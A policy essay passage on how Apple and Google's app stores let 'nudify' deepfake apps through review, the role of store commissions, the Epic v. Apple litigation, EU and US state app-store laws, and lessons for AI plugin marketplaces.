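Apple and Google both had rules, reviewers and reporting tools when investigators found dozens of apps that make fake nude or sexualised images of real women. In a January investigation, the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store (*TTP Report*, 2026). Google's rules prohibit apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple's prohibit overtly sexual material (IBTimes UK, *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In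 Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*).

The "nudify" apps had over 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. One of them, DreamFace, was rated for ages 9 and up on Apple's store and 13 and up on Google's. The download total doesn't measure how many people made nude images, since some of the apps had other uses.

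That versatility also helps explain how the apps passed review. A reviewer who tests an image editor on a photo of a dog sees only ordinary edits. Reviewers of AI apps face this problem constantly, because whether the app does harm depends on what the user asks for.

The app stores are still to blame for their search results. In April, Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores' autocomplete and advertising had directed users to apps that create nude deepfakes. Nearly 40% of the top results for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" could create them, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing "nudify" deepfake apps* (2026). The top result for "deepfake" in the App Store was a paid advertisement for a face-swapping app. The stores could have returned no results for "nudify", since anyone who searches for it has stated a banned purpose. An AI marketplace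 has an advantage because its model can refuse such a request before considering any app.

The stores' commission is one possible cause. They take as much as 30% of in-app sales, according to Android Authority, so they could have earned up to $35 million from these apps. A coalition of 55 groups made this argument in May when it asked state attorneys general to act against both companies for profiting from deepfake abuse, according to EPIC (2026).

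But Apple alone took in more than $100 billion from services in its 2025 financial year, so $35 million shared between two companies is a weak motive for tolerating a scandal. Apple removed 28 of the apps within days of hearing from the investigators and the broadcaster CNBC, so it could evidently act once it was told about them. The more likely explanation is that the stores lost little by not looking for such apps, which fits Hua and Spier's prediction for a platform that isn't liable. The commission made the problem slightly worse by giving the stores a small gain from each sale.

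If so, AI platforms shouldn't expect to avoid such failures just because they charge no commission. OpenAI earns nothing when a harmful plugin makes a sale, but it also loses little if nobody notices the plugin. A platform could hire outsiders to search for banned apps every month and publish what they find.

### Courts and laws that limit the stores

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of the App Store. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims but ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. Apple allowed links to outside payment options but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. The judge held Apple in contempt in 2025. An appeals court upheld that ruling that December but told the judge to reconsider what Apple may charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling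 in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025).

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide one question, whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order. It will hear arguments on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that 32 states and the District of Columbia sided with Epic in November, as did Spotify and Microsoft.

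For now, US apps can link to outside payment pages and Apple collects nothing on those sales, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. That may change, because Apple has proposed commissions of 5% to 15% on linked purchases (Wilts, 2026, *Epic Games presses Apple on 'linked-out' fees*). In a separate case, a jury found that Google had monopolised Android app distribution and billing, and Google has since introduced lower, tiered fees.

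The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to let people install apps from other stores and to let developers advertise outside offers freely. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting such offers, and Apple challenged the fine in court that July. The Act's list of regulated services includes virtual assistants, the category most likely to bring a product like ChatGPT under the Act.

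Some US states, meanwhile, want stores to exercise more control, at least over children:

| State | What the law requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | Passed in March 2025 as the first such law; its original timetable started the stores' main duties in May 2026 and lets parents sue from the end of the year |
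| Texas | Much the same, including for purchases inside apps | In effect while a court challenge continues |
| California | Devices ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age bracket to apps, with no identity check | Signed in October 2025, to apply from January 2027 |

A federal judge had blocked the Texas law. An appeals court lifted the block in May 2026 because it thought Texas would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in July (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

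These laws will affect AI products mostly at the level of the app, not the plugins inside it. A Texas parent may have to approve the ChatGPT app but won't necessarily be asked about each plugin. California's law explicitly excludes services that distribute plugins that run only within another application. But the age bracket could protect users of character bots. Once a companion app receives a phone's signal that its user is 14, the company can hardly claim not to know, and California's SB 243 requires it to remind that user to take breaks.

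Age checks in app stores reduce privacy for adults as well as children in Texas, where stores must verify both. A child can also avoid the store's check by opening the same chatbot in a web browser.

### Does store control protect users or commissions?

Apple argues that its control keeps users safe. Its fraud figures partly support this, because even if it exaggerates them, a store with no checks would have let in much of what Apple stopped. ClawHub showed how quickly attackers arrive when publishing is easy.

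Apple showed users a full-page warning before they followed a payment link. Internal messages quoted in the 2025 contempt ruling in the Epic case include an employee's remark that "external website" "sounds scary, so execs will love it". The warning was at least partly meant to protect revenue, although some links do lead to scams. Revenue was also at least part of the reason for the 27% fee, since Apple didn't process those payments and could offer buyers little protection in return.

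The motives for other decisions are less clear. According to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*, in March 2026 Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, which let people create software by describing it, unless their developers made changes. Apple can't review software that doesn't exist yet, which is a real safety concern, but these apps also give people a way around the App Store.

Apple's practice in Europe helps somewhat to separate the two motives. Apple still runs a reduced review, called notarisation, on iPhone apps that people get from other stores there. This review keeps the rules on privacy, data security, hidden features and most kinds of physical harm, including the one on drug dosage calculators, but drops those on payments, the Kids category and pornography. EU law limits what Apple may insist on, so the rules it keeps may not fully reflect its own priorities. But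 notarisation shows that Apple can inspect an app's code without controlling how the app charges customers.

AI platforms already separate app review from commissions to some extent, because OpenAI and Anthropic review apps without taking a commission. OpenAI's ban on digital sales is the exception that most needs explaining. If the purpose is to prevent scams, OpenAI could let builders sell subscriptions if they pass a security check and offer refunds. Honest builders would then have income to spend on safety.
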